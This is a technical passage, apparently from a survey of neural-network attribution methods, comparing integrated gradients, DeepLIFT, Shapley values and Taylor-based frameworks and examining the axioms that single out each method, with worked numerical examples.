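Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, wrote several methods as versions of backpropagation. The ordinary derivative of the output with respect to a feature is a sum over all routes from that feature to the output. Each route contributes the product of the weights and activation function slopes along it. They keep the routes and weights but allow a slope other than the ordinary derivative at each activation function φ. Here z is the function's input for the example being explained and z′ is its input at the baseline.

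| Method | Slope at each activation | Sum over routes multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | φ′(z) | xᵢ |
| ε-rule | φ(z) / z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | (φ(z) − φ(z′)) / (z − z′) | xᵢ − xᵢ′ |
| Integrated gradients | φ′(z), with the whole sum averaged along the line | xᵢ − xᵢ′ |

The ε-rule in this table gives each neuron's bias a share of the relevance. In f, the bias gets −1 and the features get (3, −1), whereas the z-rule above leaves the bias out and gives the features (1.5, −0.5). Giving the bias a share doubles the feature attributions here, and papers can easily leave unstated whether they do this.

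In this form, Rescale is a one-step approximation to integrated gradients. It replaces each activation's slope with that activation's average slope between z′ and z, then multiplies the averages. Integrated gradients multiplies the slopes at each point, then averages the products. On x₁'s route through g, the average slopes are 2/3 and 1, so Rescale gives 3 × 2/3 = 2. But the two ReLUs are on at the same time for only half of the line, so integrated gradients gives 3 × 1/2 = 1.5.

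Comparing the slopes also yields conditions under which methods coincide:

| Methods that agree | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ε-rule and gradient times input | Every activation is a ReLU | ReLU(z)/z equals the derivative |
| ε-rule and Rescale with a zero baseline | No biases, and φ(0) = 0 | Every z′ is 0 |
| Rescale and integrated gradients | One hidden layer, with any baseline | Each z changes at a constant rate along the line |
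| All four, and switching off one feature at a time | A linear model with a zero baseline | The slopes are the same everywhere |

The condition φ(0) = 0 holds for ReLU and tanh but not for the sigmoid. At z = 0.01 the sigmoid is about 0.5, so the ε-rule's slope there is about 50, although the sigmoid's true slope never exceeds 0.25. In Ancona and colleagues' experiments with sigmoid networks, the rule concentrated the attribution on a few features.

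They also compared the methods on networks for digits, photographs and film reviews, by checking how well the shares given to random sets of features predicted the effect of removing those features. Rescale and integrated gradients behaved almost alike, except in a recurrent network, which reads text word by word and multiplies internal quantities together. The formulas above use the ordinary derivative for products, which breaks completeness. In their example, ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), the output at (3, 1) is 2, but the Rescale formula gives 2 to each feature, for a total of 4. Integrated gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3. A separate rule for products that averaged over the two orders in which the factors can change would give 1 and 1.

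On a shallow network for the film reviews, all the methods gave nearly the same results. Ancona and colleagues concluded that the network was close to linear, with each word contributing independently of its context. The methods did not agree in this way on the recurrent network, which had the same accuracy, 87.3%. Several methods may therefore agree because the network is close to linear on that task, so their agreement is poor evidence that any of them would be right about another network.

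All the methods in the framework multiply by the feature's value or by its change, and Ancona and colleagues explain why with an investment example. Suppose capital in ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, and someone invests $100,000 in the first asset and $1,000 in the second. The plain gradient measures how much an extra dollar in each asset would add to the final capital. This is $1.05 for the first and $10 for the second, so an extra dollar should go to the second. Gradient times input gives the amount each asset contributed to the final capital, which is $105,000 for the first but only $10,000 for the second.

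The framework leaves out RevealCancel, which needs separate slopes for rises and falls in the same activation, and the z⁺-rule, which discards weights. Ancona and colleagues objected to deep Taylor decomposition's assumption that nothing counts against the output. In their digit experiment, removing the pixels with the most negative attributions raised the score, so some pixels did count against the output.

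### Additive models of present and absent features

Lundberg and Lee set aside how a method computes its shares and treat the shares themselves as a small model of the network. Let zᵢ be 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The explanation is then

G(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where φ₀ is the output with every feature absent and φᵢ is the share of feature i. Completeness means that G is correct when all the features are present. The next table compares f with three such models at (3, 1), where an absent feature takes its baseline value of 0.

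| Features present | f | Shares (1.5, −0.5) | Shares (2, −1) | Shares (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No additive model can match all four outputs, because 2 + 0 is not 1. The Shapley values in the third column miss two outputs by 0.5, while each of the other pairs misses one output by 1. In general, Shapley values minimise a weighted sum of squared errors among the additive models that are exact for no features and for all of them. Lundberg and Lee derived the weight for a set of s features out of n:

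(n − 1) / (C(n, s) · s · (n − s))

C(n, s) is the number of sets of s features that can be chosen from n. With four features, each set of one or three has weight 1/4 and each pair has weight 1/8. Kernel SHAP solves the regression with these weights. LIME fits the same kind of model with weights chosen by rule of thumb, so its shares need not add up to the output.

Besides LIME, the form covers DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and three older methods based on Shapley values. All six use the same equation, but each defines an absent feature differently, so their φᵢ can reflect different comparisons. DeepLIFT sets an absent feature to its reference value. LIME replaces an absent patch of an image with an average of its surroundings, and sets the count of an absent word to zero. Shapley regression values, one of the older methods, retrains the model without the feature.

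Integrated gradients is not one of the six methods that "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" groups together, although its attributions also define an additive model. Its attributions depend on what the network does when features are partly present, which the binary vector z cannot represent. For example, the functions x₁x₂ and x₁x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), return the same output for every combination of present and absent features, so their Shapley values are both (1/2, 1/2). Integrated gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) for x₁x₂ and (1/3, 2/3) for x₁x₂².

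Which treatment is better probably depends on the data. A pixel at half brightness is an ordinary pixel, so the network's response to it may be worth including. For text, there is much less reason to include the values in between, because they don't correspond to real words.

### Independent and joint effects

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, expand the output in a Taylor series around the baseline, including the higher-order terms. The terms that contain only feature i add up to its independent effect ψ(i). The terms that contain every feature in a set S, and no others, add up to their joint effect J(S):

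F(x) = F(x′) + Σᵢ ψ(i) + Σ_S J(S)

In their example, a network's score for "study room" is 3 · book + 2 · desk · lamp · book, where each object counts as 1 if it is in the picture and 0 if not. With all three present, the score is 5. The book adds 3 on its own, and the three objects together add another 2. Shapley values divide this joint effect equally, so the book gets 3⅔ and the desk and lamp get ⅔ each. Switching off one object at a time gives the book 5 and the other two 2 each. These add up to 9 because this method counts the joint effect three times.

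Deng and colleagues prove that these joint effects equal a quantity from game theory, the Harsanyi dividend, which needs only outputs with features present or absent. For two features it is

J = F(both) − F(first only) − F(second only) + F(neither)

In the running example at (3, 1), the independent effects are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the joint effect is 1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −1. Integrated gradients and Shapley values split the −1 equally. Rescale on g gives all of it to x₂, and the z⁺-rule gives all of it to x₁.

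The 2023 paper judges methods by three principles:

- The attributions should cover nearly all the terms of the expansion.
- An independent effect should go only to its own feature, and a joint effect only to the features involved in it.
- The shares of each effect should add up to exactly that effect.

Two of the fourteen methods are new here. Grad-CAM scores image regions using a convolutional layer's outputs and their average gradients, and prediction difference replaces a feature with several different values and averages the effects.

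| Methods | Treatment of joint effects | Principle broken |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, expected gradients, Rescale | Shared in proportion to each feature's exponent | None |
| Shapley values, DeepSHAP | Shared equally | None |
| RevealCancel | Half to the positive side and half to the negative, then by exponent | None |
| Gradient times input, ε-rule, Grad-CAM | Omitted | Coverage |
| Deep Taylor, αβ-rule | Effects of negative contributions passed to positive ones (for the αβ-rule, also the reverse) | Only the features involved |
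| Switching off one feature, prediction difference | Given in full to every feature involved | Exact total |
| Switching off a patch of pixels | Given in full to every pixel of every patch involved | Only the features involved; exact total |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values differ in how they treat exponents. For the term x₁²x₂x₃², integrated gradients gives the three features 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5 of the effect, while Shapley values give each a third. An earlier paper, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), works through x₁x₂² + x₁³x₂ + x₁²x₂x₃² at (10, 2, 1). Integrated gradients gives x₁ 1,593.3 and x₂ 566.7, while Shapley values give each 1,086.7. The paper recommends Shapley values for neighbouring pixels and integrated gradients when the features are investments, because those who invest more deserve more. But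 integrated gradients divides each term according to the exponents, not the amounts invested. If the function were x₁x₂, both methods would give the two investors 10 each, even though one had invested five times as much.

### How far the Taylor verdicts can be trusted

The same research group has changed its assessments of these methods as its principles changed. In *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020), Deng, Zou and colleagues found that DeepLIFT assigned the higher-order terms wrongly, but DeepLIFT passed on that point in their 2021 and 2023 papers. The 2020 and 2021 papers also required an unbiased baseline, and integrated gradients failed that requirement. The 2023 paper dropped it, and integrated gradients satisfied all the principles. Grad-CAM satisfied all three principles in 2021 but failed on coverage in 2023. The group had excused it in 2021 because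 it explains only the last part of the network, which a first-order expansion may approximate well.

Part of the change arises because the earlier papers expanded around the input and the 2023 paper expanded around the baseline, which changes which effects count as independent. Measured from the baseline of the running example, the independent effects are 2 and 0 and the joint effect is −1. Measured from the input, by removing features instead of adding them, the independent effects are 1 and −1 and the joint effect is +1. Switching off one feature at a time therefore gives only independent effects by the 2021 account, but counts joint effects more than once by the 2023 account.

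A more serious limit is that the results for DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition cover one layer at a time, and passing at every layer does not guarantee passing for the whole network. For example, a network that computes f − g always returns 0, so all its independent and joint effects are 0. But Rescale gives it the attributions for f minus those for g, which at (3, 1) are (1.5, −0.5) − (2, −1) = (−0.5, 0.5). These attributions add up to 0, as completeness requires, but dividing up effects that are all 0 cannot produce them.

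The Taylor expansion also works poorly for ReLU networks. Near (0, 0), f is constant at 0, so all its derivatives there are 0 and the Taylor series is 0 everywhere. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion does not apply to ReLUs and suggest reasoning about softplus instead. This only partly helps, because the series for the softplus log(1 + e^(βz))/β around zero converges only when z is within π/β of zero. As β grows, the softplus gets closer to a ReLU and this range shrinks. The Harsanyi dividends are still well defined because they need no derivatives, but the exponents are not well defined.

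Stopping the series early can cause large errors even in smooth networks. In 2020, Deng and colleagues compared integrated gradients with a version that used only first- and second-order terms. The average difference was 0.12% for a polynomial, 3.5% for a fully connected sigmoid network and 40% for a convolutional network. They blamed the truncated expansion, which missed 42% of the convolutional network's output change. They also excluded guided backpropagation because it does not analyse a change in output.

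### What a common form can settle

The three frameworks help explain why methods disagree. If Rescale and integrated gradients produce different maps, the modified-gradient form traces the difference to products or to activations whose inputs change unevenly along the line. If integrated gradients and Shapley values differ, the cause is how the network behaves when features are partly present.

These frameworks are less useful for choosing a method, because each groups methods by the property it was built to describe. Ancona and colleagues present DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as an approximation to integrated gradients. Lundberg and Lee present DeepLIFT as an approximation to Shapley values, under the assumptions that the features are independent and the network is linear. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader can't tell from them whether Rescale should approximate integrated gradients or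 Shapley values.

Deng and colleagues found that methods satisfying all three principles were usually better at predicting the effects of altering an input, but they warn that satisfying the principles does not make a method ideal. In the running example, the principles require the joint effect of −1 to go to x₁ and x₂ in shares that sum to −1, but they set no limit on the size of either share. Giving 9 to x₁ and −10 to x₂ would satisfy them and make the attributions for f (11, −10).

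## Which sets of axioms single out which method

Something else is needed to rule out attributions such as (11, −10) for f. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only one family of methods satisfies four axioms, and that integrated gradients is the only member of that family that also preserves symmetry. Both steps of the argument had gaps, which later papers closed by adding further axioms. Some of these axioms suit neural networks better than others.

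### The argument of 2017

The family consists of path methods. If γ(t) is a path that leaves the baseline at t = 0 and reaches the input at t = 1, then

aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

For each feature, the path method adds up the slope times the feature's movement along the path. For f at (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the path through (3, 0) gives (2, −1), the path through (0, 1) gives (1, 0), and the straight line gives (1.5, −0.5).

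Every path method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues, citing Friedman's 2004 theorem on cost sharing, claimed that only path methods satisfy all four. The claim has to include weighted averages of path methods, because an average of two methods that satisfy these axioms also satisfies them. Shapley values are such an average, taken over the n! paths that switch one feature at a time.

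The second step was a theorem that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry. For F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the share of x₁ is the area under the path and the share of x₂ is the area above it. A path that stays on one side of the diagonal therefore gives two interchangeable features unequal shares. A path that crosses the diagonal might balance the two areas, but flattening the product everywhere except on one stretch between crossings makes the shares unequal again.

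### Paths that loop

Friedman's theorem, which is about sharing costs, assumes that the cost is zero when nobody demands anything, that it never falls when demand rises, and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, and completeness then requires some negative attributions.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the theorem fails without these assumptions. Their counterexample again uses F = x₁x₂, now with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), where the output is 0 at both points. A path that goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0) gives the attributions (1, −1). Attribution along this path satisfies all four axioms, but no average over monotone paths, on which each feature moves in only one direction, can give this result. Every monotone path between these two points keeps x₂ at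 0, so both attributions would be 0.

The same trick produces (11, −10) for f. Each trip around the rectangle from (0, 0) through (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0) adds 1 to the share of x₁ and subtracts 1 from that of x₂. Nine trips followed by the path through (3, 0) give (9, −9) + (2, −1) = (11, −10). The four axioms therefore don't limit the size of the shares. The 2022 paper left open whether every method that satisfies them is an average over paths that may contain loops.

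It fixed this by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that if the output never falls as features move from their baseline to their actual values, no feature gets a negative share. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods. The weights may depend on the input and the baseline but not on the network.

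Linearity extends the new axiom's consequences from non-decreasing networks to any network with bounded slopes. Adding a steep enough linear function to such a network makes the sum non-decreasing, so Friedman's theorem applies to the sum. Completeness and dummy fix the attributions of the linear function, and subtracting them leaves the attributions of the original network.

For f at (3, 1), the repaired theorem allows only the pairs (1 + s, −s) with s between 0 and 1. It excludes (11, −10) and also the (0.5, 0.5) given by deep Taylor decomposition's w²-rule. The axiom is easy to accept for input features but less obviously right for neurons inside a network, whose values can rise and then fall as the input moves along a straight line. Conductance is a path method that follows those values, so its path need not be monotone.

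### Paths that symmetry does not exclude

*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) points out a different gap in the symmetry theorem. Symmetry preservation constrains the path only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. In that case, the path must keep the two features equal throughout.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple example:

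γᵢ(t) = xᵢ′ + (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · t^((xᵢ − xᵢ′)²)

Features that change by the same amount move together along this path, so it preserves symmetry. From (0, 0) to (3, 1), however, the path is (3t⁹, t). By the time the outer ReLU of f switches on, x₂ has covered about 95% of its distance, so the attributions are about (1.05, −0.05) instead of (1.5, −0.5).

Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line, but people use other paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the network to reduce noise in the attributions, and includes an argument that the method preserves symmetry as long as symmetric features stay equal along the path. But because the path depends on the network, the attributions for a sum of two networks may not equal the sum of the attributions for each.

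Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried a stronger symmetry axiom, under which swapping the values of two interchangeable features in both the input and the baseline must swap their attributions. This axiom still allows paths other than the straight line. For example, a method can use the straight line everywhere except between (1, 0) and (2, 1), where it goes through (2, 0), and between the mirrored points (0, 1) and (1, 2), where it goes through (0, 2).

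Adding affine scale invariance, the axiom that a change of units should not affect the attributions, singles out the straight path even when the features have unequal values. If we measure x₁ in units three times as large, the input (3, 1) becomes (1, 1). The two features now have equal values, so symmetry forces the path to be straight, and it stays straight when we change the units back.

Lerma and Lucas also corrected the proof of completeness. The 2017 paper assumed only that F is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase function meets that condition and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. The proof works if F is Lipschitz continuous (its steepness has an upper limit) and differentiable at almost every point of the path.

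### The repaired theorems

These are the axioms that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add to the usual ones:

| Added axiom | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Non-decreasing positivity | If the output never falls on the way from baseline to input, no share is negative. | If F(γ(t)) never decreases on any monotone path γ from x′ to x, then aᵢ ≥ 0 for all i |
| Affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's units in the network, the input and the baseline leaves the shares as they were. | a(x, x′, F) = a(T(x), T(x′), F∘T⁻¹), where T replaces xᵢ by c·xᵢ + d and c ≠ 0 |
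| Proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the shares are proportional to the features' values. | If F(z) = G(z₁ + … + zₙ) and x′ = 0, then aᵢ = k·xᵢ with the same k for all i |
| Symmetric monotonicity | A feature with a smaller slope everywhere gets no larger a share per unit of change. Unchanged features get zero. | If ∂F/∂xᵢ ≤ ∂G/∂xⱼ everywhere between x′ and x, then aᵢ(F)/(xᵢ − xᵢ′) ≤ aⱼ(G)/(xⱼ − xⱼ′) |
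| Monomial rule | In a product of powers, the shares are proportional to the exponents. | If F(z) = (z₁ − x₁′)^m₁ · … · (zₙ − xₙ′)^mₙ, then aᵢ = F(x) · mᵢ/(m₁ + … + mₙ) |

Together with the usual axioms, they give five results:

| Axioms | What remains |
|---|---|
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | Weighted averages of monotone paths |
| The same four, a single path, symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | Integrated gradients |
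| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Integrated gradients |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity | Integrated gradients |
| The monomial rule, plus a condition that attributions for a function's Taylor approximations converge to those for the function | Integrated gradients, for functions that equal their Taylor series near every point |

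The table omits implementation invariance because all five results define an attribution as depending only on the function, which excludes DeepLIFT. The first four results apply to ReLU networks wherever the required integrals exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that as increasingly sharp softplus functions replace the ReLUs, integrated gradients converges to its value for the ReLU network, provided the line does not run along a bend.

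The main reason to require a single path is to save computing time. This requirement excludes Shapley values because they use more than one path, which is no reason to think their attributions are wrong.

Proportionality comes from investment, where each dollar should earn the same if the return depends only on the total invested. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this looks more sensible for cost sharing than for machine learning, since few networks depend only on the sum of their inputs. But affine scale invariance extends the axiom to weighted sums, and a single neuron computes a function of a weighted sum. Together, the two axioms require dividing the change in a neuron's output in proportion to wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′), as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule does. For the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1), this gives (3, −1), whereas Shapley values give (2.5, −0.5), so preferring the Shapley answer here means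 rejecting proportionality.

The theorem holds because the other functions can be built from functions of weighted sums. For example, x₁x₂ = ½[(x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²]. With a zero baseline, proportionality assigns x₁ a share of x₁(x₁ + x₂) in the first square and all of x₁². Half the difference between these two amounts is x₁x₂/2, so the two features share the product equally.

Symmetric monotonicity is very restrictive, though it seems modest. For example, let F = x₁x₂² and G = x₂³/3, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The slope of F in x₁ and the slope of G in x₂ are both x₂², so the axiom requires x₁'s share of F and x₂'s share of G to be equal per unit of change in the input. Both inputs change by 1, so the shares themselves must be equal. G depends only on x₂, which gets the whole 1/3, so x₁ must get 1/3 of F and x₂ the other 2/3. The axiom is reasonable for someone who thinks slopes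 are the right measure of influence at every value between baseline and input, but someone who doubts that those values are meaningful has no reason to accept it.

The monomial rule provides the weakest independent support because it nearly assumes the conclusion it is meant to support. It also has little direct bearing on ReLU networks, which have no Taylor series at their bends.

Each characterisation fixes the class of methods in advance, but not all of them fix the path. The results based on proportionality and symmetric monotonicity start from all methods with a single baseline and derive the straight line. Sarpong and Commey's caution that every characterisation fixes both the class and the path is therefore too strong, although it does apply to *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026), which proves that axioms determine the attribution formula for a given path and treats the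 choice of path as the remaining problem. None of these theorems determines the baseline.

### Integrated gradients against Shapley values

*The many Shapley values for model explanation*, by Sundararajan and Najmi, explains how the two methods are related. Suppose we divide the change in each feature into m equal steps, treat every step as a separate player, and add up the Shapley values of each feature's steps. As m grows, almost all random orders of the steps stay close to the straight line from the baseline to the input, so for smooth functions these totals approach integrated gradients.

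For example, for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) with one step per feature, (0.67, 0.33) with two and (0.75, 0.25) with three. As the number of steps grows, they converge to (1, 0), the integrated gradients attribution.

Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods agree on any function that is the sum of a multilinear function and functions of single features. In a multilinear function, no feature is raised to a power. The importing firm's bill is multilinear, so both methods divide its rise of 86 into about 8.6 for the amount, 62.3 for the price and 15.1 for the exchange rate.

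Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions when a function multiplies powers of its features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use F = (x₁ − x₁′)¹⁰⁰(x₂ − x₂′), with both features 2 above their baseline values, so the total to divide is 2¹⁰¹. At every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input, the slope in x₁ is 100 times the slope in x₂. Integrated gradients therefore gives x₁ 100/101 of the total and x₂ 1/101, while Shapley values give each half.

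There is a case for the equal split, which they call naive. If either feature returns to its baseline value, the output falls to zero, so both are equally necessary. The 100-to-1 split also depends on how one records the features. For example, the volume of a cylinder is proportional to r²h, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the radius two thirds of the attribution and the height one third. If the network receives the area of the base instead of the radius, each gets half. Affine scale invariance does not cover this change because squaring is not a change of units. Shapley values give half each in both cases, since they use only the features' baseline and actual values.

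Sundararajan and Najmi describe the choice as one between the axiom of proportionality, which leads to integrated gradients, and the axiom of demand monotonicity, which leads to Shapley values. Demand monotonicity requires that if the output never falls when feature i rises, then raising xᵢ never lowers feature i's share.

The function (x₁ + x₂)³ illustrates proportionality. At (5, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the attributions sum to 216. Integrated gradients gives (180, 36), which has the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, while Shapley values give (170, 46).

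The minimum shows integrated gradients violating demand monotonicity. Keep x₂ at 3 and raise x₁ from 2 to 4. The output rises from 2 to 3, but integrated gradients gives all the credit to whichever feature is smaller, so the share of x₁ drops from 2 to 0. The drop happens suddenly as x₁ passes 3, an instance of the result in *A Rigorous Study* that integrated gradients for a ReLU network can be extremely sensitive to small changes in the input. The Shapley value of x₁ rises smoothly from 1 to 1.5. (Sundararajan and Najmi's paper gives Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for the minimum at (5, 1), but its own formula gives 0.5 each.)

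Sundararajan and Najmi's proofs relied on cost-sharing theorems by Friedman and Moulin and had a gap similar to the one in the 2017 paper. They claimed that linearity and affine scale invariance reduce any attribution problem to two cost-sharing problems. With a single feature, a method that returns F(x′) − F(x), the change in output with the wrong sign, satisfies both axioms but contradicts the claim. Adding non-decreasing positivity as an axiom makes the reduction valid. Their result for Shapley values also depends on this reduction.

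### What the Shapley theorem leaves out

Sundararajan and Najmi mainly object to how people cite Shapley's original uniqueness theorem. The theorem takes as given a function v that assigns a number to every set of players, and does not specify how to obtain v from a network. Different ways of obtaining v give different Shapley values, and people can cite the same theorem for each.

One option is to define v(S) as the expected output given the actual values of the features in S, estimated from the training data. This can violate the dummy axiom. Suppose the model returns x₂², and nearly all the data consist of (1, 1) and (1, 2) in equal numbers, with a very rare case (5, 5). For the rare case the output is 25 and the average is about 2.5, which leaves about 22.5 to divide between the features. Knowing either feature identifies the case, so each gets half, although the model ignores x₁. An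 auditor checking that a model ignores a person's sex could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, where the other seven still received non-zero attributions. When they added a tiny amount of noise, which made every patient's values unique, all ten features received identical attributions. Their Baseline Shapley method, which sets absent features to their baseline values, gave the unused features zero.

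They also found a gap in the theorem of Lundberg and Lee, who had argued that symmetry follows from their other axioms. Switching the features in one fixed order satisfies those axioms but not symmetry. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, it gives the last feature 1 and the others 0. DeepSHAP also violates symmetry, because its shares in this product depend on which two features the network multiplies first, as they do in AttnLRP.

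### Proposals to replace the axioms

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that for a smooth function, completeness, dummy and linearity imply

aᵢ(F) = ∂F/∂xᵢ(x₀) · (xᵢ − xᵢ′) + aᵢ(R)

where x₀ is any chosen point and R is what remains of F after a first-order expansion there. If similar functions always get similar attributions, the last term has a limit that depends on how strongly F curves. They conclude that every method satisfying the axioms behaves much like gradient times input.

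This conclusion holds only for nearly linear functions. The limit also grows with the number of features, and it becomes useless for ReLU networks because a smooth approximation to a ReLU curves more sharply as it gets closer to the ReLU. The formula also gives no reason to prefer the gradient at the input. The first term for f is (0, 0) if x₀ is the baseline (0, 0), but (3, −1) if x₀ is near the input (3, 1).

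Integrated gradients doesn't meet Taimeskhanov and Garreau's condition on similar functions. The function 0.01 · sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) never differs from zero by more than 0.01, but integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives attributions of (100, −100), because the function is steep all along the straight line between those points. The Shapley values are at most 0.01 in size. This is a weakness of integrated gradients, but not the one they set out to show.

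One approach keeps only the linearity axiom and builds attributions up from very simple models. These are indicator functions, which return 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. The user decides what share each feature should get for each box, and sums of these functions can approximate any continuous model. The attribution for the whole model is then a weighted average, or more generally an integral, of its outputs. For a ReLU network, this reduces to a sum over its linear regions.

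In the two-feature example, with values between 0 and 1, the share of x₁ is the average output when x₁ keeps its actual value and x₂ varies over its whole range. If F = x₁, the shares at (1, 1) are (1, 0.5). The second feature gets 0.5 although the function does not depend on it, and the shares sum to 1.5 although the output is 1. The shares are legitimate measures of average output, but they no longer divide one output among its causes. The framework also includes Baseline Shapley, which is a weighted sum of outputs, so choosing a method within the framework means choosing the weights.

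Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, instead drop linearity and keep the other Shapley axioms. They object that a linear method cannot distinguish many games that differ substantially. For example, f and the additive model with shares of 1.5 and −0.5 have the same Shapley values, though some of their outputs differ. With 20 features, a linear method reduces more than a million outputs to 20 numbers. They report promising results in a test that adds features in order of importance. Any method that returns 20 numbers must still lose most of the information, so dropping linearity can help only by changing which differences between games the method preserves.

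### Choosing by the added axiom

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists and suggest that the less common axioms indicate where integrated gradients is preferable. Proportionality suits features that are amounts of the same thing, such as money from several investors. Symmetric monotonicity suits features whose intermediate values are meaningful, such as the brightness of a pixel. Computing Shapley values instead requires images in which some pixels are black and the rest are unchanged.

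Shapley values suit features that are either present or absent. If a feature can only be 0 or 1, x₁ and x₁¹⁰⁰ are the same on all real data, so there is no reason for the exponent to affect the shares. Demand monotonicity also matters when people will compare explanations. If a higher income never lowers the score, a loan applicant whose income has risen would be puzzled to find that income now contributes less to it. *Explaining Risks* (2025) divides the risk in financial models among their inputs. It uses Baseline Shapley because this preserves more of the desired axioms than other versions do, and it considers monotonicity axioms in particular.

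For the hidden layers of a network, a change of coordinates may matter more than a change of units. Apollo Research's post *Interpretability* assumes that the individual coordinates of a hidden layer have no special status. It proposes that if we rotate them so that the layer's whole activation lies along one coordinate, that coordinate should get the full attribution. Only a straight path from zero stays on that coordinate, which favours integrated gradients. This argument assumes that the path stays the same when the coordinates rotate. If Shapley values were instead recomputed in the new coordinates, they would also give everything to the one coordinate that changed. The proof sketch also relies on Friedman's theorem, so it needs the same repair as the 2017 argument.

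No attribution method satisfies both proportionality and demand monotonicity together with completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies proportionality and the last four axioms, and it fails demand monotonicity on the minimum of two numbers.

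## Assumptions that all four methods share

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepSHAP share several assumptions, and the choice between proportionality and demand monotonicity matters only to someone who accepts them. All four assign a single number to each feature the network receives as input, such as a pixel or token. They also depend on how the network behaves at inputs that may be unrealistic, and they treat features that change together in reality as if each could change alone.

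### One number per feature

The function x₁x₂ equals 6 at (2, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients and Shapley values both attribute 3 to each input. They give the same attributions for 1.5x₁ + x₂, which also equals 6 at (2, 3). But setting x₁ to 0 lowers the product by 6 and the sum by only 3.

For the sum, therefore, a feature's share equals the effect of removing it, but for the product it does not. No complete method can avoid this mismatch, since giving each feature in the product a share of 6 would make the total 12.

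One remedy is to report a number for each pair of features as well. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, start from the fact that an integrated gradients attribution φᵢ(x) is itself a function of the input. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients to that function, which gives Γᵢⱼ, the share of feature j in the attribution of feature i. For two different features it is

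Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

For a given i, Γᵢⱼ summed over all j equals φᵢ, so the sum over all pairs is F(x) − F(x′). Subtracting a feature's interactions from its attribution leaves its main effect, Γᵢᵢ. For x₁x₂, the second derivative is 1 and αβ averages 1/4, so Γ₁₂ = 2 × 3 × 1/4 = 1.5.

| Function and input | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction (counted twice) | Total |
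|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ at (2, 3) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 1.5x₁ + x₂ at (2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| f at (3, 1) | 2.02 | 0.02 | −0.52 | 1 |

The interaction distinguishes the product from the sum. The main effects of 1.5 are harder to interpret, because neither feature affects the product when the other is 0. The Harsanyi dividend would assign the whole 6 to the pair.

A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so a program that used them to compute the values for f would find no interactions. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with a softplus, which needs no retraining. The row for f gives the limits of the resulting values as the softplus gets sharper. For a single neuron, Janizek and colleagues' bound on the number of integration points grows with the square of the sharpness, so a closer approximation to the ReLU can take much more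 computation.

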